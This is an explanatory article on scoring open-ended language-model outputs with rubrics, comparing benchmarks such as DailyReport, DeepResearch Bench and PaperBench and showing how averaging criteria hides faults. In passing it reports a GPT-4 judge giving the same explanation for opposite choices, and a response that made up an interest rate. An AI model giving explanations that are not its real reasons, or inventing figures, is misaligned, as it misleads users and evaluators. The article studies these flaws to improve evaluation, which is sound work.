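# Scoring open-ended AI outputs with rubrics: task-level and dimension-level scores

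## What a rubric score is and what makes it interpretable

A rubric is a written list of requirements, called criteria, with rules for deciding how far a piece of work meets each one. Teachers have marked essays with rubrics for decades. Since about 2023, AI researchers have also used them to score the output of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a report or advising on a purchase. A person, or more often a second LLM, judges the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. The score can describe one response to a whole task, or a single quality, such as factual accuracy, across many tasks.

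### Why an answer key is not enough

Many tests of language models still use answer keys. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one for half of its science benchmark (a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks). The answers to the olympiad problems in that half are numbers, algebraic expressions or short phrases, so a response can be graded by whether it matches the key. The other half consists of research problems that might take a PhD scientist three to five hours or more. An answer key would miss most of what matters in a response to these problems, so the team wrote a ten-point rubric for each one, with points for correct intermediate steps as well as for the result, and had a model grade against it. They describe rubrics as the newer and less precise method, so they put the research problems through more rounds of review.

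Everyday requests often mix the two kinds. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, gives the example of a user who asks for a list of "the Chinese universities in the 2026 QS Top 100 rankings" and an analysis of "their respective strengths and weaknesses." QS publishes a yearly ranking of the world's universities, so the list nearly has an answer key, though the user does not say whether Hong Kong counts. The analysis has no answer key. One good response might weigh research output against graduate employment, another might look at teaching and cost, and matching text could not show that both are sound.

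The older measures BLEU and ROUGE compare a response with a model answer by counting the words and short phrases they share. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) dismissed such measures for open-ended questions, and thought a rule-based marking program would be extremely hard to write. For example, a response to the university query could repeat the model answer almost word for word with two universities swapped and still share nearly every phrase with it, while a better analysis in different words would share few.

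Criteria avoid this problem by describing what any good response has to do, whatever words it uses. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to recommendations and other tasks with several valid answers. Its criteria for such tasks cover how deeply the response compares the options and whether it respects the user's constraints. A criterion that mentions a specific example is optional unless the user asked for that example.

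### How a model applies a rubric

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's response. It receives a prompt containing the user's question, the response, the criteria and instructions about how strict to be, and it returns a verdict on each criterion. The verdict may be "met" or "not met", or it may be 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is then calculated from the verdicts with ordinary arithmetic.

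Much of the scoring depends on the judge's instructions, as Han and colleagues' published prompts show. When their judge checks whether a response followed the user's instructions, it takes one criterion at a time and must find the required content in the body of the text, not just in a section title. A full match scores 1. A response that names the year's top ten films but omits some of the directors scores 0.5. The judge must not consider at this stage whether the content is true, so a list of the wrong universities presented as the QS top 100 can still get full marks.

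A separate procedure measures factual accuracy. A model extracts the objective claims from the response and turns them into search queries, a checking system looks for evidence on the web, and the factuality score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. To assess the reasoning, the judge sets the factual claims aside and checks the analytical passages for contradictions, faulty inferences and muddled wording.

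The simplest way to combine verdicts is a weighted average. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark each criterion *r* has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which an annotator assigns according to how much the criterion matters to the request, and a verdict *y* of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The score for the task is

$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, y_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

A task-level score is one number for a response to a whole task. If a task has three criteria weighted 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, a response that fails only the second scores 1.4 out of 2.0, or 0.7.

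### Rows and columns

The university query has three subtasks, or parts that a grader can mark separately: the list, the strengths and the weaknesses. A dimension is a kind of quality that applies across many subtasks and tasks. Han and colleagues use three dimensions. Instruction following is whether the response does everything the user asked. Factuality is whether its factual claims are true, which a judge needs a web search to check. Rationality is whether its reasoning is coherent, which a judge can decide from the text alone.

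Subtasks and dimensions form a grid. The verdicts below are for a hypothetical response that took half of its ranks from the previous year's table, gave weaknesses for only some of the universities, and inferred poor teaching from low citation counts.

| | Instruction following | Factuality | Rationality | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The list** | Is there a list, limited to the 2026 top 100? 1 | Are the universities and ranks right? 0.5 | (no reasoning to judge) | 0.75 |
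| **The strengths** | Does every listed university get some? 1 | Are the facts behind them right? 1 | Do they follow from those facts? 1 | 1.00 |
| **The weaknesses** | Does every listed university get some? 0.5 | Are the facts behind them right? 1 | Do they follow from those facts? 0 | 0.50 |
| **Column average** | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | **0.75** |

A reader can average the verdicts in this grid in several ways. Averaging a row gives the score for one subtask, and here the weaknesses subtask scores lowest. Averaging a column gives a dimension-level score, which uses only the verdicts on that dimension. Averaging all eight verdicts gives the task-level score, 0.75. Averaging the three column scores instead would give 0.72, because the rationality column has an empty cell and each of its remaining verdicts therefore counts for more. Even a grid this small needs a stated rule for combining verdicts.

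The columns are slightly useful for a single response. They are more useful when a benchmark combines the grids of many tasks, because factuality applies to nearly all of them, whereas "the weaknesses" is specific to this task. Some benchmarks also keep the criteria constant. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, uses one rubric with 46 criteria for all 50 tasks, and a domain expert adds notes on what an adequate report on each topic should cover. Han and colleagues keep only the three dimensions constant and write new criteria for every subtask.

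Analytic grading marks each criterion separately, while holistic grading considers all the criteria at once and gives a single overall judgement. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms from education to LLM judges. The two methods are easy to confuse because both can produce one number for the whole task. The 0.75 in the grid is analytic because it comes from eight recorded verdicts. A judge that reads the same response and writes "7 out of 10" leaves no record of how the response did on each criterion.

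The word "rubric" can be confusing. When Han and colleagues report 3,546 rubrics and the LifeSearch team reports 4,014, both are counting single criteria.

### From essay marking to task-specific rubrics

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had a large number of judges grade the same student papers and found that more than half the variability in the grades was random error or the personal preference of the individual reader. A rubric leaves less room for both by specifying in advance what readers should look for. In education, a rubric usually also describes what the work looks like at each level of quality. Teachers call a bare list of yes/no items a checklist, a distinction AI researchers seldom make.

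Early LLM judges gave holistic scores. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider six factors, including accuracy, depth and creativity, and give one rating from 1 to 10. Checklists followed within a year. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. For example, an instruction to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, and then summarise them in two sentences became eight questions, including whether each review is one sentence long. Human annotators agreed with one another more often on these questions than on an overall score from 1 to 5, particularly for the harder instructions.

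By late 2025 the checklists had grown into long rubrics, each written for a single task. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) supplied 2,593 criteria for research reports, all written and reviewed by people, with partial credit when a response partly meets a criterion. LifeSearch (October 2026) has 203 tasks with an average of about twenty criteria each, and the benchmark took more than 4,500 hours of human work. Developers now also use rubric scores as rewards when training new models, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes. A badly built score can therefore do harm well before anyone publishes it in a ranking.

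### What "interpretable" means here

Most of these researchers give interpretability as a reason for the extra work. Qin and colleagues call overall scores opaque, and Han and colleagues make a similar complaint about coarse rubrics that cover a whole task. Elsewhere in AI, interpretability usually means trying to explain a model's behaviour by examining the numbers and connections inside its neural network. A rubric score describes only the text. It may locate an error in the third paragraph, but it doesn't explain what happened inside the model that wrote it. The judge is usually a neural network too, and just as opaque. *ExecRubrics* (2026) concedes that rubrics are more interpretable than a single rating because a reader can inspect each criterion, but adds that what a criterion means in practice still depends on how the judge reads it.

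People also call a score "interpretable" if it comes with a readable explanation. Zheng and colleagues use the word this way, but one of their own examples shows that a readable explanation isn't enough. They had GPT-4 judge which of two answers about business etiquette in Japan was better. It chose the answer that came first, with the explanation that this answer was more detailed. When they swapped the order, it chose the other answer, with the same explanation. Both explanations were readable, but neither can have been the whole reason for the choice.

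A more useful definition has three parts, each of which someone can check.

1. A reader can trace the score to particular faults.
2. The score points to what the developer should change.
3. Equal scores mean comparable quality.

The grid lets a reader trace a score back to specific judgments, which a bare "7 out of 10" does not. Someone who doubts the 0.75 can look at the 0.5 for the list's factuality, find the ranks the judge marked wrong, and check them against the QS table. If those ranks are right, the reader has found a mistake by the judge.

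An accurate description of a fault may not show a developer what to change. Wrong ranks suggest a need for better searching or more careful reading of sources, but more searching is unlikely to fix an unsupported inference from citation counts to teaching quality. A developer can test whether the scores separate these cases by repairing one fault and grading again. The score for that cell should rise, and the others should stay roughly the same. If tidier prose also raises the factuality score, the grader's general impression is affecting the separate scores (psychologists call this the halo effect), and the factuality score doesn't reliably show what needs fixing.

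The third part is the hardest to satisfy, and a long list of criteria does not guarantee it. Even a single verdict can fall short, since under Qin and colleagues' strict rule, one hotel review that runs to two sentences earns the same "no" as ten that do. Averaging verdicts can also give very different responses the same score. Suppose a second response to the university query gets 0 for both verdicts on the list, then flawlessly describes the strengths and weaknesses of the wrong universities. Six of its eight verdicts are 1, so it also scores 0.75. A user could correct the first response's errors in a few minutes with the QS table open, but the second response is useless to the person who asked, however accurate its analysis. They tie because the plain average assumes that each criterion contributes independently of the others, as *ExecRubrics* says of weighted sums in general, while here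 the value of the analysis depends entirely on the list.

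## What one score for a whole task hides

Under a plain average, a useful response and a useless one both scored 0.75. Many rubric-based benchmarks publish this kind of score, usually as a weighted average, and some of its faults remain no matter how many criteria the rubric has.

### Points earned over points available

The usual formula is the weighted average from LifeSearch, extended so that a response can also lose points. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria, uses it. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, took it over for 1,100 questions in law and finance. For task *j* the score is

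$$s_j = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, y_r}{\sum_r \max(w_r,\ 0)}$$

As before, *w* is a criterion's weight and *y* is the verdict on it (1 if the response does what the criterion describes, 0 if not), but the weights can now be negative. A criterion with a negative weight describes something a good response avoids, such as discussing a section of the tax code that has no bearing on the question, and a response that does it loses points. Only the positive weights count in the denominator, so a perfect response scores 1 and a very bad one can score below 0. The model's overall score is the mean over all *n* tasks, or 0 if that mean is negative:

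$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\right)$$

The second average also loses information. A model that scores 0.8 on every task gets the same *S* as one that scores 1 on four-fifths of the tasks and 0 on the rest. Someone who relies on the model for medical advice would want to know which one they have.

### Two ways to score 0.8

Suppose the rubric for the university query has ten yes/no criteria, each worth one point, and is used to score three responses. The first analyses the wrong universities. The second makes no serious mistake but lacks a comparison table and a link to the ranking. The third gets the list of universities and their strengths right but leaves out their weaknesses.

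| Criterion | Wrong universities | No table or link | No weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the Chinese universities in the 2026 top 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Gives their correct ranks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Gives strengths for every university it lists | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Backs each strength with a fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Explains why each strength matters to students | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Gives weaknesses for every university it lists | 1 | 1 | 0 |
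| 7. Backs each weakness with a fact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Explains why each weakness matters to students | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Puts the comparison in a table | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10. Links to the ranking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.7** |

The two responses at 0.8 tie because any point can stand in for any other. A table and a link make up for the wrong universities, which is called compensation. The same thing happens in *REVIEWGROUNDER* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which grades AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers by adding eight scores. Seven of them give up to 2 points each for good qualities, such as a constructive tone, and the eighth subtracts up to 2 for false or contradictory claims. A review with severe false claims and an excellent tone therefore gets the same total as an otherwise equal review that is accurate and rude. The paper also provides the eight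 separate scores, which make the compensation visible.

Unequal weights reduce compensation but don't eliminate it. If the correct list counted for ten points and everything else for one, the response about the wrong universities would fall to 8 out of 19, or 0.42, while the one without a table or link would get 0.89. A negative criterion can lower the score further. With one point per criterion and an eight-point penalty for analysing universities outside the top 100, the first response would score 0 out of 10. But whoever writes the rubric has to foresee the error and guess the right penalty. Another option is to combine scores without adding them. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how many research directions a report covers and how deeply it follows them, then combines the two scores using a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A report with 0.9 for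 breadth and 0.1 for depth would get 0.5 from an ordinary average and 0.3 from a geometric mean.

Compensation concerns how much a success should offset a failure elsewhere, but criteria 3 to 8 first raise the question of whether the successes are real. The response about the wrong universities earns six points for strengths and weaknesses that nobody asked about. Its table and link are small but real merits. The six points reflect no merit, but nothing in the formula connects criterion 4 to criterion 1. Giving the list more weight makes those six points a smaller part of the total, but the response still earns them.

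Dependence between criteria also has the opposite effect, in the last column, where a response loses three points for one omission, leaving out the weaknesses. It therefore scores below the response about the wrong universities, although its user gets a correct list and half of the analysis. Akyürek and colleagues have a rule that no criterion may repeat another, so that a model is not penalized twice for one mistake. The rule would not help here because criteria 6, 7 and 8 are not repeats. A response can name a weakness without backing it up, or back it up without explaining why students should care. All three criteria must fail together only when the response leaves out the weaknesses altogether. The order of the two responses depends on how finely the rubric's author chose to divide this part. With one criterion about weaknesses instead of three, the response without them would score 7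 out of 8, or 0.88, and the response about the wrong universities would score 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

### Adding unlike things

A total score also treats a point for a table as equivalent to a point for a sound explanation. Park and Han (2026) examined the effect of this in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* by breaking total scores down by criterion. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 LLM essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The LLM essays averaged 71.79 and the student essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points. Two criteria, correct spelling and a suitably formal register, accounted for 8.19 points of the gap, or about 45%. All 72 ratings of LLM essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 reached it for register. The student essays had the highest or joint highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing.

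The LLM essays won by a wide margin on a total that depended heavily on spelling and register. The rubric gave half its points to expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the official Korean framework that the readers had consulted. The LLM essays stayed ahead under the other weightings that Park and Han tried, but the weights affected the size of their lead and which dimensions contributed to it. The sample is small, and the readers guessed at each essay's source while scoring it, so the figures are much weaker evidence about student and LLM writing in general than about this rubric and this panel.

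The total score was more reliable than the scores for some individual dimensions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the three readers' averaged scores was 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. A total can be more reliable than its parts because adding many verdicts lets some individual differences cancel out. A separate creativity score from this panel would have been more specific but much less reliable. Still, the total doesn't measure creativity, and the panel's averages ranked students and LLMs in the opposite order on creativity from their order on the total.

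Scales can differ even when every verdict is yes or no. Suppose the author rewrites criterion 1 as a penalty, "lists a university outside the 2026 top 100", worth −1. The maximum drops to nine points. The response about the wrong universities meets eight of the remaining criteria and loses one point, and the response without a table or link meets seven and loses none. Both now earn seven points out of nine, so their scores fall from 0.80 to 0.78 although neither response has changed. Akyürek and colleagues note this effect and correct for it when they compare categories of criteria, some of which contain far more penalties than others. They add the largest possible penalty to the top and bottom of the fraction, which here gives (7 + 1) / (9 + 1), or 0.80 again.

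### Are earlier benchmarks really too coarse?

Han and colleagues built DailyReport partly in response to such problems. It tests search agents, which are systems that search the web repeatedly and write up what they find. Its 150 tasks come from trending topics and users' comments on platforms such as Weibo, Reddit and Facebook. Of these, 100 mainly involve collecting facts and 50 call for more analysis. The benchmark has 3,546 scoring criteria, about 24 per task. The team tested 17 systems: five commercial research agents, six models with search tools, and the same six models running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

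They criticize existing benchmarks for setting specialist tasks that few users would ever need, and for scoring them with coarse, task-level criteria added up linearly. The university query illustrates the second criticism. They propose cascade scoring, which counts factuality and reasoning only to the extent that the response did what the user asked, and importance levels for subtasks.

"Coarse" could refer to the size of the criteria, to how a benchmark combines them, or to what it publishes. Four of the benchmarks in Han and colleagues' comparison grade long reports by research agents, and they differ in all three respects. In *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the criteria for each task. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) extracts them from investigative reports by human experts. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses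 several grading methods for different dimensions, and people wrote all the criteria in *ResearchRubrics*.

| Benchmark | Criteria | How scores combine | Published beside the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues | 100 tasks; weighted criteria in four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following, readability | Weighted sum, then compared with the sum for a reference report | Four dimension scores; citation accuracy; number of supported citations |
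| DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues | 132 tasks; 9,430 yes/no criteria (about 71 per task) on recall, analysis and presentation | Share of criteria passed, all counting equally | Three dimension scores |
| LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues | 100 tasks; checklists for coverage and presentation, error counts for consistency and citations, paired comparisons for depth | Plain mean of four dimensions | Those four scores; depth and citation accuracy for some or all systems |
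| *ResearchRubrics* | 101 tasks; 20 to 43 criteria each, weighted from −5 to 5, with half credit | Points earned over points available | Each category's share of the failures |

The complaint about linear addition is fair to all four benchmarks, but the complaint about coarse criteria is not. It fits DeepResearch Bench II least, although Han and colleagues cite that benchmark as an example. DeepResearch Bench II has three times as many criteria per task as DailyReport. Its team makes much the same complaint about earlier benchmarks, and requires each criterion to check a single fact or inference and to contain the expected answer. For example, a criterion has to name the reason for the loss of labour in small cities, rather than just check whether a report gave reasons.

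A rubric in that style for the university query would name each university and the weaknesses an expert had found in it, so an analysis of the wrong universities would earn almost nothing, even without a special rule for dependence. Double penalties would be at their heaviest, however, because every criterion about a missing university would fail. The rubric would also give no credit for a sound analysis that the expert had not thought of. Since each number in the expert's report needs its own criterion, a passage with ten figures can count for ten times as much as the conclusion drawn from them.

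Even when a rubric has detailed criteria, combining them into one score can hide differences between systems. On DeepResearch Bench II, Qwen3-Max Deep Research scored 39.25 overall and Grok Deep Search 39.23, but Grok scored much higher on presentation (91.42 against 74.59) and lower on analysis (42.50 against 48.04). All the systems' totals are much closer to their recall scores than to the average of the three dimensions, so recall evidently supplies most of the criteria and dominates the ranking. Readers can see this because the team also publishes the dimension scores. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), on a newer research agent, likewise gives the official total alongside the pass rate for each dimension.

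LiveResearchBench provides a starker case, in which Deerflow+ and Grok-4 Heavy had nearly the same average score (72.9 and 72.3) but different strengths. Grok-4 Heavy covered 89.3% of the checklist items drawn from users' requests, while Deerflow+ covered only 61.6%. Deerflow+ was better at attaching sources to claims, scoring 81.4 to Grok-4 Heavy's 64.7.

The average that brings them together also mixes scales. Coverage is a percentage of items passed. The citation score starts at 100 and drops with each missing or misplaced citation, by an amount that the designers chose. If they had halved every citation deduction, Grok-4 Heavy would have averaged 76.7 and Deerflow+ 75.3, and the order would have reversed without a word of any report changing. (This assumes that no report had already reached the bottom of the scale.)

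*ResearchRubrics* has detailed, weighted criteria but reports its results in less detail. Besides the total score, it gives the share of an average task's failures that falls in each category, which depends on how the agent does in the other categories. If an agent fails four criteria on synthesis and four on citations, synthesis accounts for half its failures. Once the developers fix the citations, synthesis accounts for all of them, though it is no worse than before. *ResearchRubrics* warns that a total score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or just a lack of polish. The benchmark contains the information a reader would need to tell which, since weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, mark mandatory criteria and smaller weights mark optional ones.

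DeepResearch Bench raises a different difficulty, because its total looks like a percentage of something and isn't. The judge scores the report and a reference report on the same criteria, and the final score is

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A report as good as the reference therefore gets 0.5, which the team reports as 50. The references came from Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, whose own score of 48.88 was the highest. Du and colleagues tell readers to look at the rankings and relative differences instead of the absolute values. But *ResearchRubrics* compares its own top result, 67.7% of the available points, with leading systems' scores below 50 on DeepResearch Bench, and takes the agreement as a sign of fundamental limits in how the agents work. A score of 48.88 means nearly level with another machine-written report, and doesn't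 measure how much of the task either report got right.

Only the point about dependence in Han and colleagues' complaint still holds. In these four designs, a criterion almost always earns its points regardless of whether the others were met. The exception is the citation check in LiveResearchBench, where the judge first tests whether a link works, then whether the page is relevant, and only then whether it supports the claim. The benchmark's average does not include that check.

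### When one number is enough

Someone choosing between two systems for a fixed purpose ultimately has to rank them. A company picking an agent to write market summaries for its staff, for example, must decide whether better coverage justifies more unsourced claims. A total score with explicit weights at least makes that tradeoff visible and consistent.

The total then has to predict what the buyer cares about, on tasks like the buyer's own. Testing this requires comparing totals with people's judgements of whole responses. Checking that the judge marked each criterion correctly is not enough, since every verdict in the ten-criterion table is correct and the total still misleads. Du and colleagues compared totals with expert judgements on 50 of their tasks. Three experts scored reports by four agents on each task, and the team measured how often its overall score ranked a pair of reports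 in the same order as the experts did. This comparison is suitable evidence for choosing a report that experts would prefer, but weaker evidence that a report is safe to act on, because experts, too, can overlook a false figure in a fluent report.

A score validated for one purpose may not suit another. Park and Han cite the measurement theorist Michael Kane's view that what a writing score means depends on the quality it is supposed to capture, the people it covers and its intended use. Their 100-point total could reasonably serve a school that wants correct formal prose, but not a magazine looking for original essays. The range of tasks also matters. The legal half of PRBench covers twelve topics. On its criteria about advanced corporate and international tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. A tax practice should choose between them by those scores, regardless of the average over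 all twelve topics.

Knowing which of two systems is better doesn't settle whether to release it, because the better one may still be unacceptable. Mandatory criteria help with the release decision if points earned elsewhere can't make up for failing one. Under such a rule, the response about the wrong universities would fail on criterion 1, regardless of its table and link.

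## Splitting a task into subtasks and writing the criteria

In the ten-criterion rubric for the university query, four criteria gave points for a comparison table, a link to the ranking, and explanations of why each strength and each weakness matters to students. The user asked for none of these and never mentioned students. Without those criteria, the response that lacked only a table and a link scores 6 out of 6 and the one about the wrong universities scores 4 out of 6, which breaks their tie at 0.8 without changing the formula. But the response about the wrong universities now ties with the one that leaves out the weaknesses, so better criteria don't solve the problem of dependence.

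### Dividing up the request

Han and colleagues use three rules to divide a request into subtasks. Atomicity means each subtask is a single unit, usually with one type of constraint. Coverage means the subtasks together include everything the user asked for. Traceability means every subtask comes from the request. They also sort users' requirements into nine types. The table shows how these types apply to the university query.

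| Constraint type | What it fixes | In the university query |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The information to deliver | The universities, their strengths, their weaknesses |
| Scope | Boundaries of time, place, subject or source | Chinese; 2026 QS ranking; top 100 |
| Completeness | How exhaustive the answer must be | All such universities, with strengths and weaknesses for each |
| Quantity | Exact targets, such as a word count | None |
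| Format | Layout and structure | A list |
| Setting | A given background, persona or set of data | None |
| Attribute | Style and point of view | None |
| Action and rule | Steps or methods to follow | Arguably "analyze", which calls for more than description |
| Function | A practical purpose the output must serve | None stated |

Scope and completeness constraints can't be separate subtasks, since "in the 2026 top 100" means nothing without a list to apply it to. A rubric writer can therefore start with the content, which here gives the three subtasks in the grid, and then attach each scope or completeness constraint to the subtask it applies to. Strengths and weaknesses are the same type of constraint, but it is sensible to make them separate subtasks because a response can cover one and omit the other.

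To check coverage, the author goes through the request word by word and finds a subtask for each requirement. The word "respective" is easy to miss, but it means that each university needs its own analysis, so a general passage on Chinese higher education would not be enough. To check traceability, the author traces each subtask back to the words that require it.

Traceability, if applied too literally, would exclude sensible requirements that users leave unsaid. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) had annotators include such requirements when they followed from the request. For example, a walking tour for the elderly needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Those criteria can still be traced to the word "elderly", whereas nothing in the university query implies a table.

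None of the three rules settles whether Hong Kong's universities count as Chinese for this user. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) faced many similar gaps when they built *PaperBench*, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. They asked an author of each paper to fill the gaps and gave the agents the clarifications along with the paper. Nobody can ask this user what they meant, but the rubric can accept either reading as long as the response makes clear which one it uses.

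### Making a criterion checkable

A first attempt at a criterion for the third subtask might read "Gives a clear and comprehensive analysis of the universities' weaknesses." Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether a response meets it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected experts' complaints about 85 rubrics and sorted them into nine kinds of fault, with rules for recognizing each. Under those rules, "clear" and "comprehensive" are too subjective unless the rubric gives a threshold, a checklist or examples. The criterion also combines two qualities in one verdict, so a grader has no obvious way to score a clear analysis that covers only half the universities.

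The tempting repair is a number: "Gives at least three weaknesses for each university." Graders would agree on this one, but the user never asked for three, and a response could pass by padding. It would also fail a response that gave two serious weaknesses and stopped. A better version uses the three dimensions from the grid:

- Instruction following: "For every university it lists, does the response name at least one weakness specific to that university?" (1 for all of them, 0.5 for some, 0 for none)
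- Factuality: "Are the facts given for these weaknesses correct, according to QS's published indicators or official figures?"
- Rationality: "Does each weakness follow from the facts given for it?"

The first criterion still covers many universities, but a grader can give a partial answer 0.5. The second names its sources because "the facts are correct" tells a grader what to verify but not how. Aich and colleagues illustrate this fault with a rubric for adding up 30 invoices whose only criterion is that the totals are correct, with no totals supplied.

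### Lists, dimensions and trees

Most of the benchmarks described so far use a flat list of criteria for each task. A reader can trace a lost point to a requirement, but has to work out which requirements belong together.

Scoring every task on the same dimensions, such as coherence and accuracy, allows comparison across tasks but doesn't identify particular errors. Broad criteria may also fail to distinguish between responses. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared criteria at several levels of detail, using physicians' criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench. LLM judges picked the better of two responses most often when the criteria were written for the particular query. With broader criteria, they often passed both responses, which resulted in a tie.

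A weighted tree records both the main parts of a task and the detailed requirements within them. In Starace and colleagues' rubrics, the root is the reproduction of the whole paper, and its children are the paper's main contributions. These are divided further until each leaf is a single pass/fail requirement. Only the leaves are graded directly, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. If a branch makes up a quarter of the total score and a leaf makes up a third of that branch, the leaf counts for a twelfth of the total.

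A reader can start at the total score, find the lowest-scoring branch and follow it down to the failed leaves. There are three types of leaf, which check whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether it produced the paper's result. A reader can therefore tell a programming error from a program that the agent never ran.

The tree also keeps a part of the task from gaining weight just because the author split it into more criteria, as it would in a flat list. If the six criteria that passed the traceability check are grouped into three equally weighted branches, one for each subtask, the response about the wrong universities and the response without weaknesses both score 0.67, no matter how many criteria the weaknesses branch contains.

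Requirements in one branch of the tree can depend on those in another. Starace and colleagues put each requirement after the ones it relies on, but the rubric doesn't record exactly which requirement depends on which. They suggest adding those links in future.

### Who writes the criteria

Expert rubrics take a long time to write. For each of the 20 rubrics in PaperBench, two engineers wrote a draft and one of the original paper's authors corrected it, which took many tens of hours over several weeks. The team also tried having models write complete rubrics, but the results were unreliable even after much work on the prompts, and the long machine-written rubrics were hard to review.

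Zhang and colleagues measured how much an LLM judge's accuracy depends on who writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference, favouring pairs in which the worse response looked better because it was longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, usually into four to six criteria. Seven LLM judges then chose the better response under three conditions. GPT-5.1, for example, was right 51.5% of the time with no rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.9% with the human one. Every judge was 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human rubric than with its own. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, since these were chosen to be hard. But the criteria are the likely cause of the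 gap, because the judge and the procedure stayed the same.

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. It is too harsh to call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, as Zhang and colleagues do, because some may be reasonable, and a method that writes 15 criteria against a human list of five will have many left over even if it finds all five. But length doesn't fully explain the mismatch, since the method with the shortest lists, averaging 4.4 criteria, still had 54% unmatched.

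Some of the generated criteria favoured the worse response. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded a response that asked for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that made up a rate of 3%.

Models are better at naming general qualities, such as coherence, than at noticing specific omissions, such as a missing interest rate. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) asked five models, now old ones such as GPT-4o, to propose dimensions for dialogue, summarization and instruction-following datasets. Given only a task description, the models proposed about five or six dimensions per dataset, and between 67% and 92% of the distinct ones corresponded to dimensions that people had used.

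Dhole's medical examples show the same weakness. For a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery, the physicians' criteria cover what to do about a prolapsed umbilical cord and penalize advising manoeuvres she couldn't perform on herself. A rubric that the model Qwen3-14B wrote without examples has a criterion for "clear, actionable steps for contacting emergency services". It also mistakenly assigns −5 points to a response that avoids suggesting home management without professional care, so a judge applying that criterion literally would penalize the safe response. Such errors may help explain why responses averaged −0.04 under these generated rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians'.

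Showing the model 20 rubrics for similar medical queries brought its criteria closer to the physicians'. The share with no close match fell from 56% to 41% for the physicians' criteria and from 56% to 42% for the generated ones. These figures depend heavily on what counts as close. With a looser threshold, only 9% of the criteria generated without examples had no match. However, the examples also increased the share of near-duplicate pairs from 13% to 17%.

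Han and colleagues take the middle course, in which models draft the subtasks and criteria and people revise them. The whole benchmark took over 500 hours of human work, including choosing topics and writing tasks. This approach is attractive because people can remove an invented requirement faster than they can write twenty good ones, though they may not notice what a plausible draft leaves out. It is unclear how much the editing improves the criteria, because Han and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts and the final scores against human judgments but did not compare edited criteria with unedited ones.

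### Refining generated criteria

If models write poor criteria at the first attempt, they might improve them by seeing how real responses fare. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use the following procedure:

1. A model reads the request and eight sample responses, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
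3. The procedure discards any new criterion that favours a weak model's responses over a stronger model's, and any that largely repeats an existing one.
4. It stops once it has rejected 15 proposals, on the assumption that the model has run out of useful ideas.
5. It gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together.

For instance, if seven of eight responses passed "analyses each university's weaknesses", step 2 might replace it with "names a weakness specific to each university" and "supports each weakness with a fact". In a good split, a response that meets all the child criteria also meets the parent criterion, a rule Starace and colleagues follow in their trees. A response that meets only one child criterion gets partial credit instead of a pass or a fail.

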